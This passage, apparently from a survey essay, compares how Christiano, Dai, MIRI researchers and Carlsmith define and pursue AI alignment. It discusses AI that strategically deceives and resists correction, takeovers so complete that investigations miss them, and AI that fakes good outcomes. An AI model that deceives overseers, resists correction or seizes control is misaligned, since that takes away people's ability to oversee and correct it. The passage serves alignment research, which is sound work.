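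Dai still holds this concern. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains open. They may deploy an AI despite illegible problems, which are obscure to them. He adds that solving a legible problem can therefore do harm, by removing a reason to wait while illegible problems remain. A recipe that satisfied Christiano's definition but left operators open to philosophical error could have this effect. His list of illegible problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

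ARC has not settled the matter either. One of its researchers says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI to. He favors an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to their future selves. It must also distinguish making the world good from making the user *think* the world is good, which he considers a real technical problem. The AI in the first row of the table does not make this distinction.

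Christiano's current approach partly avoids the word "trying". In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he explains that a successful analysis of a chess program would give a lower chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, without ever reporting that it isn't trying. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model starts to take over. This would be much easier to check than intent. But it would miss a takeover so complete that no investigation would reveal it, and Christiano says that case needs more philosophical work.

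Another commenter there doubts that anyone can find alignment by examining a model. Whether an employee followed a manager's intent depends on what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, whom the work affected and whether there was time to ask. Most of these facts are outside the employee's head. This is a good objection to any test that uses only a model's weights. It is weaker against Christiano's definition, which already mentions the operator, but it shows that a test must specify a situation as well as a system.

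### Proposal and counterexample

People who cannot define alignment may still recognize a clear failure. In 2021, Christiano described a research method that makes use of this. He limited himself to "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, and he worked as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm that is meant to match an unaligned benchmark.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
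3. If there is one, revise the algorithm or replace it. If there isn't, specify the algorithm in more detail and look again.

Several of the proposals in earlier sections belong to one such sequence, which went from human scores for predicted videos to amplification and then to imitative generalization. Christiano next looked for a story in which imitative generalization fails. Suppose the best description of the world simulates individual atoms and includes a simple way to read off the camera's data. Adding a note about which atoms make up a person would not improve the predictions and would make the whole description less probable, so the search leaves it out. He found that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of a world that contains that computer. But the story works again if the description uses larger units that are just as alien to people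 as atoms, so he kept it as a reason to improve the method.

One commenter compared Christiano's method to a technique for writing programs automatically. In that technique, one procedure proposes a program that handles every known test case, and another looks for an input on which it fails. Each failure becomes a new test case. This replaces the hard problem of finding a program that works for every input with two easier searches. If the second search is exhaustive and finds nothing, the program is correct. In Christiano's method, people do the second search by trying to think of failures, so they may find nothing even when a failure exists.

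The method can therefore refute the claim that an algorithm works in every plausible situation, since a single plausible story of failure is enough, but it cannot confirm that claim. As evidence that an algorithm works, Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find such a story. Before deploying the algorithm, he would also test it on hostile inputs and deliberately worsen its training in every way that his arguments allow. Experiments would also have to measure the overhead. An argument might show that it is bounded, but it matters greatly whether the aligned system needs 1.01 times the resources of the benchmark or 101 times.

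Even a refutation depends on judgment, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether a proposal has failed. Shah pointed out that he could object to any proposal by saying that nobody fully controls what an algorithm learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano wanted a more specific story of what the model learned, why training favored it, and how this leads to disaster. He adds a few details and counts the story as plausible if there seems to be some way to fill in the rest. Shah liked the method but did not think he could apply it himself.

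Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, partly because egregious misalignment felt to him like a strange failure that people should be able to avoid. One commenter objected that such misalignment is the default result of strong optimization and that nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano compared it to insecure software, which is also common but comes from avoidable mistakes. The comparison explains his optimism but gives little support for the figure. He more or less conceded this when he said it would be crazy to be confident on the basis of such intuitions.

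By 2026 he had based his hopes on a more testable claim. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He says ARC will give up on any method that does not scale as well as training itself, a stricter rule than waiting for a plausible story.

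### Designing AI from principles

The MIRI researchers in Taylor's comparison would avoid the problem of arbitrary algorithms by choosing the algorithm themselves. They hoped to understand reasoning well enough to write down an idealized version of it. Taylor's example is minimax, a rule for games such as chess. A player using it assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and chooses the move with the best outcome on that assumption. People could have discovered the rule by paying attention to how they think during a game. They can therefore explain a minimax program's move by imagining themselves taking the same steps.

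We have no such explanation for a neural network. A network trained to guess which mathematical statements are true may guess well without anyone learning how to reason about statements they can't yet prove. MIRI's researchers were suspicious of calling a system aligned when no one has that kind of understanding.

Their goal needs only one aligned system, but that system has to stay ahead of every rival. Taylor reports that one of them, Nate Soares, thought victory required an aligned project with a substantial first-mover advantage. Christiano's counterpart needs no lead, because it uses the same technology as its competitors. He also had reasons to doubt that principled design would produce the strongest AI: good reasoning may be as messy as biology, and the success of deep learning suggests that the most capable systems usually learn their rules.

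Events have favored Christiano on that last point, but he now largely accepts MIRI's diagnosis. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple math problems, and he considers this lack of understanding the root of the alignment problem. His solution still differs from MIRI's because ARC's explanations are meant for algorithms, not people. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

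### Dai's case for unavoidable costs

Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought that aligning an AI to complex human values would probably take extra work, because an aligned AI is more complicated to design, write, maintain and secure. An AI that maximizes paperclips has a simple goal at its core, while an aligned one might have a human controller there, whom attackers can target. Each new version of an aligned AI also risks losing the alignment of the last. Another commenter added that a capable AI can in principle have any goal, but that this leaves open how hard it is to give it a particular one.

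Christiano agreed that there would be some overhead. He wanted to know whether it would be 1,000%, 10% or 0.1%, and had seen no strong argument that the overhead must grow in proportion to the whole system. Dai's list does not provide one, since a human controller or a security review could shrink as a share of the total as systems grow.

His stronger argument is that aligned AIs may lose time waiting for humans. If AIs can gain by merging or redesigning themselves, unaligned ones can do so immediately, while aligned ones may have to wait for people to decide whether doing so is safe. Making the AI faster only increases the share of time it spends waiting. To avoid this delay, people would have to settle such questions in advance or trust the AI to settle them.

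The two also disagreed about how much such problems reduce the value of solving alignment. In Christiano's rough calculation, P₁ is the chance that people learn to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P₂ is the chance that they do so before the next hurdle, such as a destructive technology or a philosophical problem they must solve in time. Solving alignment is worth 1 − P₁ if there is no later hurdle, but only P₂ − P₁ if there is one. With P₁ = 20% and P₂ = 60%, the value falls from 80 percentage points to 40. Christiano argued that it would fall by at most half, because people who survive the arrival of AI would have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next hurdle. Dai thought that estimate was much too high. He added that even unaligned AIs would have reason to prevent most destructive technologies, but they could exploit a philosophical problem that holds back their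 aligned rivals.

### Safety and access to the benefits

Carlsmith's standard does not use a benchmark algorithm. He would say that people have solved the alignment problem if they avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, build superintelligent agents, and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. If they never build such agents, he would say they have avoided the problem. If they build them safely but lose most of the benefits, he would say they have handled the problem but not solved it.

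Carlsmith doesn't require the agents to share human values. If a laboratory controlled a superintelligent agent so well that it produced cures for diseases while wanting something else, he could count that as a solution. The same agent would not count as aligned under the provisional definition, because it isn't trying to do what its operators want. Carlsmith also doesn't require a method to keep working however capable AI becomes, so his standard has nothing like the "∀e" in the recipe formula.

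Christiano used a similar standard in 2026. He had written that today's AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked how existing methods could then be said to scale. He explained that methods "break down" when people can no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without a takeover. He puts the chance that this will happen to existing methods before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. This standard still requires competitive work but replaces "aligned" with the absence of a takeover, which is easier to recognize.

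An outcome can meet one kind of standard and fail the other. Suppose reinforcement learning has no recipe, but governments restrict it and people get most of the benefits from safer systems. Carlsmith's goals would be met even though nobody had found an aligned counterpart. Now suppose every program has a recipe that adds little overhead, but one company in a hurry applies it carelessly and loses control of its AI. People would have failed by Carlsmith's standard even though every program had an aligned counterpart. Christiano takes this second possibility seriously. He thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods will not fundamentally break down but that developers will not use them well enough.
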